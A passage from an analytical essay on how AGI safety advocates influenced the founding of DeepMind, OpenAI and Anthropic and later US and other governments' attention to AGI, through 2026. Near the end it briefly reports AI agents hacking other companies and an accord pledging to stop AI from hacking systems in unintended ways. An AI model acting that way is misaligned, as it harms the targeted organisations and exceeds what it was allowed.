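Eight years after JASON told the Pentagon that AGI was far off, Congress passed a law requiring agencies to track rivals' progress toward it. Some members of Congress receive classified briefings, and they would have had less reason to require this tracking if agencies had already been doing it to their satisfaction. The law is the best available hint about what the secret assessments lack, though lawmakers sometimes order work that agencies are already doing.

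It is hard to say who persuaded Congress. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, lists the committee as a success. ARI says it "helped ensure" that a different section, on assessing the military's AI models, survived the final negotiations, but it makes no such claim for the committee. Advocates welcomed the committee, then, but did not necessarily bring it about. By late 2025 lawmakers were also hearing about AGI from the labs.

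Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, a House amendment from June 2026, would have the Pentagon's AI work inform intelligence collection on advanced AI, including AI that acts autonomously and AI that builds stronger AI. If Congress passed it, collectors would have a list of things to look for, including recursive self-improvement, which advocates had been writing about for decades.

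### Officials who belonged to both worlds

Jason Matheny's career makes it difficult to separate what the state noticed from what advocates told it. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. He joined IARPA in 2009, managed its forecasting tournament and directed the agency from 2015 to 2018. He then founded a center for security and technology at Georgetown University, funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, and served on Schmidt's commission. After working in the Biden White House, he became head of the RAND Corporation.

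In 2016 Matheny also co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's AI research plan, which contains the passage on recursive self-improvement and human values that advocates probably influenced. His role is one plausible explanation for how the passage got there. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), published by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, records that MIRI sent the White House its own comments that year and that officials held a workshop on AI safety and control in June. MIRI called the report that followed "very promising".

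The long-range forecasters at the National Intelligence Council may have picked up similar ideas. The 2021 edition of their *Global Trends* report named runaway AI as an existential risk, along with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. Bostrom and his colleagues had been publishing similar lists for years. Neither document treated AI's dangers as a reason to get AGI first.

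Whether Matheny counts as part of the state or as an advocate depends on what someone else in his job would have done. Almost any IARPA director in 2016 would have paid for machine learning research, because the agencies had too much data and too few analysts, so that part of his work counts as the state's. Few other candidates would have known or cared much about recursive self-improvement, so if the passage came from him, it counts as advocacy, even though he was a government official at the time. The October 2022 chip controls fall in between. An official with no interest in existential risk could have supported them for military reasons, but might not have pushed as hard or as early.

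Ngo's point about labs, that a substitute from the same community is not independent, also applies here. Anyone who cites IARPA's interest in AI's long-term future as proof that the state would have noticed without advocates is partly counting the work of an advocate, Matheny. Excluding him would make little difference to level 2, however. Work's offset strategy and Project Maven grew out of rivalry with China and Russia and a glut of drone video, and there is no sign that either needed anyone from the safety community. Without Matheny, the government would mainly have lost some of its early attention to the dangers of AGI.

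## Where the frontier labs got their belief in AGI

Sam Altman, whose own company was trying to build AGI, told American intelligence officials about a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". If governments hear about AGI mainly from labs, it matters where the labs' founders heard about it. Anyone who says that states would have recognized AGI's importance without advocates has to assume that the founders did not get their belief in AGI from the safety community.

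Advocates could have given founders the idea that AGI was achievable and enormously important, the money and introductions to start a company, or the language it later used to explain AGI to the public. The idea was probably the easiest of these to find elsewhere, since anyone could read about thinking machines in a paperback, while investors willing to back an unfashionable company were much scarcer.

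### Who believed in AGI before 2010

People expected machines to outthink humans long before a safety community existed. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating toward an "essential singularity". I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The roboticist Hans Moravec and then Ray Kurzweil popularized similar expectations by extrapolating the growth of computing power.

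Enthusiasts also supplied the term AGI. TIME credits the physicist Mark Gubrud with using it first, in 1997, and reports that Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2002. Legg popularized it with his former boss, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Peter Voss, who started a company to build AGI, told Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term as the title for a book written by people who still wanted to build thinking machines.

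But the enthusiasts and the worriers were often the same people. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020), Goertzel was once director of research at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, which began as the Singularity Institute. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, describes SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky created in 2001, whose stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the point when AI starts to redesign itself and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Legg contributed to the list. In 2006 Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that ran until 2012.

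This makes it hard to say what would be missing from a world without advocates. If Yudkowsky had remained an enthusiast and never started to worry about AI, he might have run the same conference and made the same introductions. Removing only the warnings would then change much less than removing everyone who gave them. Torres counts the whole circle as "doomers", which makes the labs look more dependent on warnings about AI than they may have been.

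### DeepMind's founders and their first investor

Legg told TIME in 2023 that his forecast, a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028, came from reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than 20 years earlier, when he was a software engineer. He took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003. He already believed in AGI when his thesis on superintelligent machines won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. Legg may misremember the order of events, since he was reading Kurzweil and posting on SL4 at around the same time, but he names Kurzweil, an optimist, as the source.

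Demis Hassabis had his own reasons for wanting to build AI. Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* describes him writing a program to play the board game Othello in 1988, around the start of his teens. He later ran a video game studio and studied neuroscience. LessWrong's *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, quotes Mallaby writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

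According to Mallaby, Hassabis did share one of that crowd's assumptions. He thought the safest route to powerful AI was a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single dominant decision-maker, and imagined elite scientists developing the technology in a secluded research center. That comes close to believing that AGI would give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage, years before any government treated it that way. He may have picked up the idea from Bostrom's readers, but Mallaby also mentions the Manhattan Project and the science fiction novel *Ender's Game*.

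The evidence that DeepMind depended on advocates is much stronger for its funding. Millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells the same biography, says that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Salon adds that Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 summit and Hassabis followed Thiel to his mansion to ask for support. Thiel gave him $1.85 million. Thiel was already committed to the subject. The New Atlantis reported that he shared a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 summit and said that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

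Few other investors would probably have backed DeepMind in 2010, since Thiel liked it partly because backing it was so contrarian. By late 2012, however, he declined to invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. That year a neural network called AlexNet, from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto, had outdone earlier programs at recognizing images and set off a race to hire AI researchers. Facebook later offered more for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Facebook was therefore willing to pay for people who believed in AGI without particularly sharing their belief.

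Without the introduction to Thiel, Hassabis and Legg might have waited two or three years for money, or joined a large company and worked on AI there. Facebook and Google later bid for a team and results that Thiel's money had helped pay for, so their bids don't prove that the founders would have found backers without him. Torres writes that without the summit DeepMind might not have started, "or at least not when it did".

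The other investor critics usually mention is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* says that he discovered Yudkowsky's writing in about 2009, found it extremely persuasive and decided to devote himself to reducing existential risk. Yudkowsky fairly clearly influenced Tallinn, but it is unclear how much Tallinn contributed to DeepMind's survival. He has said that his fund missed the first investment round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* says that he was also a director, a position that may have given him more influence than his shares did.

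In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and said he thought too few people were aware of it. But he added that awareness could be "a double edged sword", because by the time mainstream researchers worried about AI, large companies or governments might start to panic in secret and set off an arms race.

### Why Musk and Altman started OpenAI

The most quoted evidence about OpenAI is Altman's Twitter post of February 3, 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). Altman wrote that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting "many of us" in AGI and helping DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable talked about AGI, and said he "was critical in the decision to start openai".

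Altman helped make that decision, so he should know what influenced it. But he was also needling Yudkowsky, who had been blaming companies like his for endangering the world, and he went on to joke that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Less than four months later, VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman's talk in London* reported a more ordinary explanation from him, that he had got involved with AI because it was "the obvious next thing" that would affect society. His remark about DeepMind was secondhand, though it fits the story of the introduction to Thiel.

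Altman's writing from before OpenAI existed is better evidence, since he did not yet have a decision to defend. In early 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject and thanked Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the head of MIRI for reading drafts. Advocates had therefore reached him before he decided to start OpenAI, which passes the hoop test but does not show that he would have ignored AI without them. That May he emailed Elon Musk that people were almost certain to develop AI whatever anyone did, and that someone other than Google should do it first.

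Musk's interest in AI predates Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014, reportedly to safeguard it for humanity. He publicly recommended the book that August, a few weeks after it came out. Many people in the safety community believe that Bostrom persuaded him that AI was hugely important. The book may well have strengthened the interest he already had.

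Musk and Altman also distrusted their rivals. LessWrong's *Book review* describes an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing people. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman later attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans, and then helped start a competitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI years afterward, says the founders feared that Hassabis would become a dictator by controlling AGI. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports his account and notes that emails released in a lawsuit support it. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes one email from February 2018, in which Musk's associate Shivon Zilis told him there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless somebody slowed Hassabis down.

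The fear that AGI could make one man a dictator makes sense only if AGI gives its first owner overwhelming power, rather than somewhat better software for translation or advertising. So OpenAI's founders apparently held something like the decisive prize view when the White House thought AGI was decades away. They could have worked it out from the idea of superintelligence alone, but Bostrom's book, which both Altman and Musk had recommended, sets out the argument at length.

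OpenAI needed advocates least for funding. Fortune lists Musk, Thiel and Hoffman among its first backers. All three were rich technology investors, although Musk and Thiel also had connections to the safety community. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years in 2017, when the lab was more than a year old and its backers had already announced pledges of $1 billion. The grant gave Karnofsky a board seat and Open Philanthropy a say in OpenAI's approach to safety, but it came too late to explain why the lab existed.

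It may have made OpenAI look more respectable to people who worried about AI. Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* treated the founding of OpenAI as good news. Members of the safety community who disliked the idea of a new competitor would have found prominent colleagues who disagreed.

### A phone call ten years before Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Some of the people involved had discussed AGI with each other by 2011. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an unusually direct record of this. It contains weeks of emails and the edited notes of a call in which Tallinn, Dario Amodei and Karnofsky, who then worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed whether the Singularity Institute deserved support.

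Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. He put both the chance that AGI would kill everyone and the chance that it would arrive within two decades at 10 percent or more. Amodei was not persuaded. He said that "there may or may not be a bomb", and thought the institute's concepts were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what happened. He suggested that Google or Facebook might change everyone's opinion about intelligent systems within a few years.

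One of Anthropic's founders had heard the advocates' case a decade before founding the company, and initially doubted much of it. He later worked on deep learning at Baidu and Google, where he saw that larger networks with more data performed better. Those results probably contributed a good deal to his belief in AGI. The call is better evidence that he took the danger seriously enough to argue about it, and that he knew the person who would later finance him.

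The emails also contain a rough version of the idea that AGI would be a decisive prize, three years before *Superintelligence* was published. Karnofsky imagined an AGI that only answered questions, but so well that its owner could use the answers to build superweapons. Turning it on "a day before anyone else" would then give the owner a decisive advantage. Tallinn asked whether rival owners would face enormous pressure to make their systems as powerful as possible and to sabotage the competition. Karnofsky later directed money to OpenAI, and Tallinn invested in Anthropic.

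Anthropic announced that Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, and that the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn put in $25 million, about a fifth of the total. The clearest outsider in the round was Eric Schmidt, who had just finished chairing a national commission on AI and security. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the crypto exchange FTX and a major donor to effective altruism, led the second round of about $580 million in 2022. According to Anthropic, Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues also invested in that round. Most of the early money came from people who worried about AI, and many of the first employees were effective altruists.

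Tallinn defended his investments in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), saying he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". If he did, indifferent investors would have funded the labs anyway, and his money changed who had a say in them without adding a competitor. If there was no such money to displace, he helped create a lab that would not otherwise have existed. Commercial money for AGI clearly existed by 2021, since Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI. It is harder to say whether any of it would have gone to a new company whose founders had just left OpenAI, partly over safety. According to Semafor's headline, Tallinn thinks he failed.

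### Researchers who never needed the warnings

Hinton's laboratory produced AlexNet without help from the Singularity Institute, and Google's researchers invented the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, while working on machine translation. The frontier labs' releases are built mainly on these two advances. Mallaby reports that when Bostrom asked Hinton why he continued his research despite expecting governments to misuse it, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Researchers with that curiosity would have made progress without advocates.

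It would not necessarily have produced much talk about AGI. Legg recalls that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, thought his 2028 forecast was crazy, and that both changed their minds only in 2023. Two of the most eminent people in the field had built the methods and watched AlphaGo, and still did not expect human-level AI soon. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also struck Mallaby's reviewer as rather shortsighted about AI's potential, though the company's founders understood it better.

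Google may have had a small AGI project of its own. Tallinn said in 2011 that the company "actually is working on AGI" and named Moshe Looks as its lead developer. But Looks, the best early example of a believer inside a large company, was listening to the same advocate, Yudkowsky. Tallinn quoted him telling other AI developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky, however annoying it was to admit that Yudkowsky was right. Tallinn also claimed that when ordinary AI developers knew about the dangers of AGI, one could often trace this to the Singularity Institute. He was defending the institute to a possible donor, so he may have been exaggerating.

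Some in the safety community say they became involved with the labs because they made up a tiny share of AI researchers but a much larger share of those who took AGI seriously, so anyone starting an AGI company was likely to find them. If so, advocates would be prominent in the labs' history even if they had persuaded hardly anyone, because AGI believers of every kind would have gathered in the same few places.

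China is a partial check, since its founders had less contact with that circle. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said that AlexNet began a new era for people in the field, and that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, made the direction clear. So he seems to have taken his method at least partly from OpenAI. It is uncertain whether he also took the aim of building AGI from OpenAI, because he could have read the same popular books as Legg, and he describes his motive as curiosity. Song-Chun Zhu's institute in Beijing looks more independent, though the city's focus on robots doesn't fit well with the idea that AGI is a decisive prize.

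### Would other labs have taken their place?

Without the advocates, similar labs might still have formed, perhaps later. Deep learning would almost certainly still have worked. Legg would still have wanted to build AGI, and Hassabis would probably have joined him or someone like him. Technology companies were paying AI researchers generously after 2012, so both would have found work, though perhaps not at a company of their own.

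There is much less evidence for the later steps. Firms normally compete, but competing to build AGI is different from competing to recognize photographs. OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so the absence of one lab would have made the next less likely. If each of the three had a 70 percent chance of a close substitute, given a substitute for the one before it, the chance of getting all three would be 34 percent. But one prominent lab might be enough to tell governments about AGI. If three unconnected groups each had a 30 percent chance of founding such a lab, the chance of getting at least one would be 66 percent. The numbers in both calculations are invented, but they show that much depends on whether the alternatives were really unconnected. Ngo raises this objection to citing one lab as proof that another made no difference.

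Mallaby leans toward thinking a race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer disagrees, because so much of the story depends on Musk and Altman. The reviewer also doubts that rivalry with China explains much of the race, since the two men seem to have started it for reasons unrelated to China.

David Manheim gives a different answer in his story of a quiet world, where companies find out late how well larger models work and pay little attention to safety. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the research. Researchers still develop transformers for machine translation, but cloud companies sell the models like extra storage, and nobody calls them general. Chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful for other reasons, so companies can eventually build a model the size of GPT-4 for a few million dollars, compared with more than a hundred million in our world.

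The evidence is strongest for the claim that discovery would have come late. DeepMind underestimated the benefits of larger models in about 2019, according to LessWrong's *Book review*, and Millicosm's *Book Review* notes that language models were never as central to Google and DeepMind as they were to OpenAI. If two of the world's richest research groups were slow to bet on large language models while a competitor was doing so in public, they might have taken several more years without that competitor.

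Manheim's assumption of silence about AGI is much less believable. He imagines not only that Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, but also that no one else seriously believed in AGI. Kurzweil would still have had millions of readers, and Goertzel would still have organized conferences. In Fearon's terms, a world without advocates is hard to reconcile with one in which Legg has no forecast for 2028.

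The sudden catch-up depends on Manheim's guess that ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, has to license its technology to several others. Without that licensing, weaker demand from AI companies could have left the world with fewer factories and worse chips, slowing the catch-up.

Some evidence supports his claim about safety research. In 2017 Amodei, Legg, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgments of which behavior they prefer. OpenAI later used this approach to make ChatGPT helpful and less offensive, so safety research helped make possible the release that brought AI to wide public attention. Businesses would eventually have wanted something similar for their customers, but they might not have paid researchers to study it five years before there was a product.

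### How much of the labs' promotion was independent

The answer depends on the lab and on what advocates are supposed to have supplied.

| Lab | Belief in AGI | Money and introductions | Public language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Mostly independent, from Kurzweil and the founders' own interests | Dependent at first, but probably replaceable after 2012 | Mixed, since the founders wanted to "solve intelligence" and also discussed the risks |
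| OpenAI | Partly dependent, with advocates adding urgency | Mostly independent | Largely dependent |
| Anthropic | Partly dependent, through OpenAI and earlier contacts | Largely dependent until after 2022 | Largely dependent |

DeepMind mostly fits the premise that the labs came to believe in AGI independently of advocates. Two ambitious researchers already had the goal, and the safety community saved them perhaps a few years of looking for money. Without advocates, AlphaGo, which shocked South Korea and helped speed up China's plans, might therefore have come later, but some similar demonstration was likely. It could have come from Google itself, which had the computers and was hiring the people.

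OpenAI's founding is harder to explain without advocates. Altman and Musk had plenty of money and would likely have noticed AI once it became fashionable. On their own, however, they might not have believed that the first owner of AGI could rule the world, and that belief made a rival to DeepMind seem urgent. Without it, they could still have started an ordinary AI company, or Altman could have gone on investing in other people's, but they probably would not have founded a company in 2015 to keep AGI out of the wrong hands.

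Anthropic's belief in AGI came almost entirely from advocates. Its founders came from OpenAI, which advocates had helped inspire, and its early investors were mostly people who wanted AI to be safe. Anthropic began to influence the race before it had released a chatbot. Mallaby reports that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product, so the timing of ChatGPT's release may be partly due to a company that advocates funded.

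The most important thing the labs took from AGI's advocates, from a government's point of view, was their way of talking about AI. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it said that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society. In 2018 its co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should convey a "better red than dead" attitude, meaning that it would rather lose a race than destroy the world to win one. Few companies describe their own product as a possible catastrophe. A large cloud provider would have had strong reasons to tell ministers that AI was useful for business, but much less reason to tell them that whoever built it first might control the future.

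In the simple timing model, the advocates' effect depends heavily on whether other labs would have replaced the ones they helped create. DeepMind's history suggests that other labs could have drawn well over half as much attention to the idea that AI works and is worth money. The known substitutes are much weaker for the idea that AGI is a decisive prize, since Hinton thought AGI was far off, Zuckerberg compared AI to 3D printing, and Google's own AGI developer was telling people to read Yudkowsky.

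## Model releases, company lobbying and government attention since ChatGPT

The way labs talked about AGI mattered more once heads of government began listening, mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Since then, officials have seen a series of startling models, and a growing number of lobbyists have explained the models to them.

### Releases and what officials did next

The table sets some well-known events beside official acts outside China and Britain.

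| Event | What officials did next |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Italy's privacy regulator blocks it at the end of March 2023 |
| March 14, 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 | President Biden discusses AI with science advisers on April 4, Vice President Harris meets four company chiefs on May 4, and senators question Altman on May 16 |
| January 20, 2025: DeepSeek releases R1 | President Trump calls it a "wake-up call" on January 27 |
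| April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos | The US Treasury and Federal Reserve summon bank chiefs on April 7, the Bank of Canada meets lenders on April 10, and Trump signs an order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2 |
| September 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic report that their AI agents hacked other companies | Trump and six companies sign an accord on September 29 |

Governments seem to have become much quicker to respond to new models. Harris met the AI company chiefs 155 days after ChatGPT's release, whereas the Treasury called in the banks over Mythos almost immediately.

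However, the dates don't establish that the model releases prompted the government's responses. Advocates published their open letter calling for a pause eight days after GPT-4 came out, so the White House could have been responding to either. The stock market may have prompted Trump's remark about R1. The model had been available for a week when Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion of its value in one day, and Trump made the remark that evening.

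Labs also release models so often that almost any official act follows one. If notable releases came at random every six weeks on average, about half of all official acts would fall within four weeks after a release by chance. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. White House officials met Altman, Amodei and other executives the same day to discuss electricity for data centers, but that meeting must have been arranged before the release.

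In the European Union, ChatGPT's release strengthened an existing effort to regulate general-purpose AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Future of Life Institute soon urged the EU to include general-purpose AI in it. A November 2021 draft mentioned such systems. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added duties for the companies that build them. As Kingdon would predict, an advocate had a proposal ready when the policy window opened, but the result was regulation rather than a race.

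Counts of speeches are limited evidence of government attention to AGI. Stanford's AI Index for 2024 reported that mentions of AI in the world's legislatures rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, which is consistent with ChatGPT having drawn legislators' attention. But the next edition, which covered 75 countries, put the 2023 figure at only 1,557, rising to 1,889 in 2024. That revision is two-thirds as large as the increase first reported between 2022 and 2023. The counts also don't distinguish a legislator who worries about deepfakes from one who wants to build AGI before China does.

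### What the labs asked for

In May 2023 Altman told senators that AI could "go quite wrong" and suggested that the government license the most powerful models. Two years later, at a Senate hearing on winning the AI race, he said that requiring official approval before a release would be disastrous.

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on a national AI plan. The March submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are a good record of what companies wanted at the time.

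| Company | How it described the stakes | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The freedom to benefit from AGI, and a narrowing lead over China | Relief from state AI laws, permission to train on copyrighted work, help with data centers and energy, export rules that would spread American AI, and faster government purchasing |
| Anthropic | AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners as soon as late 2026 or early 2027 | Tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, government tests for security risks, and better protection against theft |
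| Google | Mostly economic competitiveness and national security | National rules instead of state ones, copyright exceptions, energy, research money, and export controls that burdened American cloud companies less |

Most of these requests make sense whether or not AGI is coming. For example, a company needs the same data center permit whether the official who grants it is thinking about AGI or jobs. Anthropic's submission came closest to treating AGI as a decisive prize, because it gave an early date for extremely capable AI and proposed measures to keep rivals from getting the chips or stealing the models. But Anthropic owed more to advocates than any other lab did, so its submission is weak evidence of what an ordinary company would have told the White House.

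The government published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, that July. It promised faster permits for data centers, exports of American AI, and pressure on states with burdensome rules. This was close to what OpenAI and Google had requested, but the administration had favored light regulation before it received their letters, so the companies may have been telling officials what they already wanted to hear. The plan also described what was at stake differently from how a believer in AGI would. It said the benefits would go to whoever had "the largest AI ecosystem", which a country can achieve by selling a lot of chips and software.

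Lobbying on AI grew quickly. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organizations lobbying Washington on AI in 2022, more than 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's own lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Most of the 648 organizations were presumably ordinary businesses worried about routine regulation. The increase could also be a result of officials' attention to AI as well as a cause of it.

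Some officials repeated the labs' message about AGI. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, told the *New York Times* in March 2025 that systems fitting the term would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. He expected them to bring profound economic and military capabilities, and thought it essential for the United States to stay ahead. But Buchanan had previously worked at the Georgetown center that Matheny founded, so one can't assume that the labs persuaded him.

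In August 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that "doomer narratives" had wrongly predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. He said the best models were instead clustering at similar levels. Sacks therefore knew the argument for a decisive prize, associated it with the safety community and rejected it, even though he wanted very much to beat China.

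### The commission that wanted a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed a Manhattan Project-like program to acquire AGI, which is the clearest official use of level 4 language. The commission asked Congress for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project's supplies its highest priority rating, "DX", which puts an order ahead of almost everything else a factory makes.

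USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) reports that the commission held six hearings that year, with 59 expert witnesses from government, business, universities and think tanks. The most relevant hearing was USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), held on February 1, at which Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, gave an opening statement. Stokes testified about AI in the Chinese military. Two witnesses from RAND, which Matheny headed, discussed quantum technology and China's possible use of generative AI in influence operations. These are level 2 subjects, and a commissioner could have agreed with all this testimony without wanting a crash program for AGI.

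On the day of the report's release, Helberg told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The report offers no evidence for this. It has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a few times, always in the passages that recommend building it. It does describe China's wish to lead the AI industry and withstand American restrictions.

Critics also found basic mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a model. In one sentence, it defined AGI both as AI that is as good as or better than people in every domain and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. Someone apparently added the most dramatic recommendation without asking an AI researcher to read it.

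If the commission had good evidence that China was racing to build AGI, it would have had strong reason to publish it. The commission could still have been right that AGI would be important, even though it was vague about product names, and China could have changed its plans privately since 2017. Critics compared the claim of a Chinese race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had dozens.

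The idea of AGI as a prize seems to have reached the commission from outside its hearings. Aschenbrenner's essays had come out in June, between the February hearing and the report. Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, and he believed in general that countries quick to exploit new technology can shift the balance of power. A week before the report, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had warned a Washington think tank about a "compute gap" with China. Any of these could have influenced the proposal in time, but none proves that it did. Congress did not create the proposed program.

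### The United Arab Emirates buys a share

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) pursued AI early, but gained much of its access to the technology through deals with American companies. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, as part of a plan to depend less on oil. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had agreed to remove Chinese equipment. OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly also discussing an expansion of chipmaking with Emirati investors that could cost trillions of dollars.

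In January 2025 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, became one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. That May, during a visit by Trump, the US and UAE governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners would build a 1-gigawatt portion called Stargate UAE.

This is a large commitment for a country of about 11 million people, and it puts the UAE firmly at level 2. The labs had things for its officials to buy, and the officials did not need a safety advocate to tell them that AI could replace some of their oil income, or that hosting American chips would make them more valuable to Washington.

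It's harder to tell whether the Emiratis came to believe that AGI would be decisive. Their investments don't look like an attempt to build it first, because they depended on chips that the US government could cut off, and much of the computing power would serve foreign companies. But a small state that could never win such a race might sensibly buy a stake in a likely winner, so the investments are also compatible with a strong belief in AGI.

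### Washington's alarm over Mythos

Claude Mythos drew the fastest official reaction of any model so far. Anthropic announced that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting at short notice.

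A White House briefing also helped alarm Vice President JD Vance, who then called the heads of the biggest AI companies, according to *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) in the *Wall Street Journal*. Vance told them that such models could let attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. People can understand that danger without knowing the theory of superintelligence.

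Yet Anthropic issued a warning about Mythos as well as releasing it. Few officials could try Mythos at first, and Anthropic had discussed the model's abilities with the government before announcing them. A lab with other founders might have sold it quietly as a tool for programmers, and officials could then have learned about it from the first serious attack. But by early May OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had similar skills, to a select group. If OpenAI would have issued the same warning anyway, Anthropic brought the alarm forward by about a month, though the difference could be greater if OpenAI was following Anthropic's example.

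The alarm also sent American agencies scrambling for access to Mythos, even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A source close to the company's negotiations with the White House told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without the model. On June 1 the European Commission confirmed its own agreement to use Mythos (PPC Land, 2026). This looks a little like what Karnofsky feared, but a government that expects hackers to have such a tool soon has a good defensive reason to get it first.

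For a few weeks the US government seemed ready to regulate AI. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said in an interview that new models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Trump then postponed an order that was already much weaker than Hassett's proposal, because he feared it might reduce America's competitive advantage. The version he signed on June 2 invites companies to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

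CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach, and it attributes the order's delay and softer wording partly to technology executives. Mythos got the attention of the vice president, the Treasury and the central bank within weeks. It changed what officials feared but not their idea of what they were racing for, and the existing policy of competing with China mostly survived.

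### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which he called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors, and board committees to read the auditors' reports. They also said they would work to stop their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

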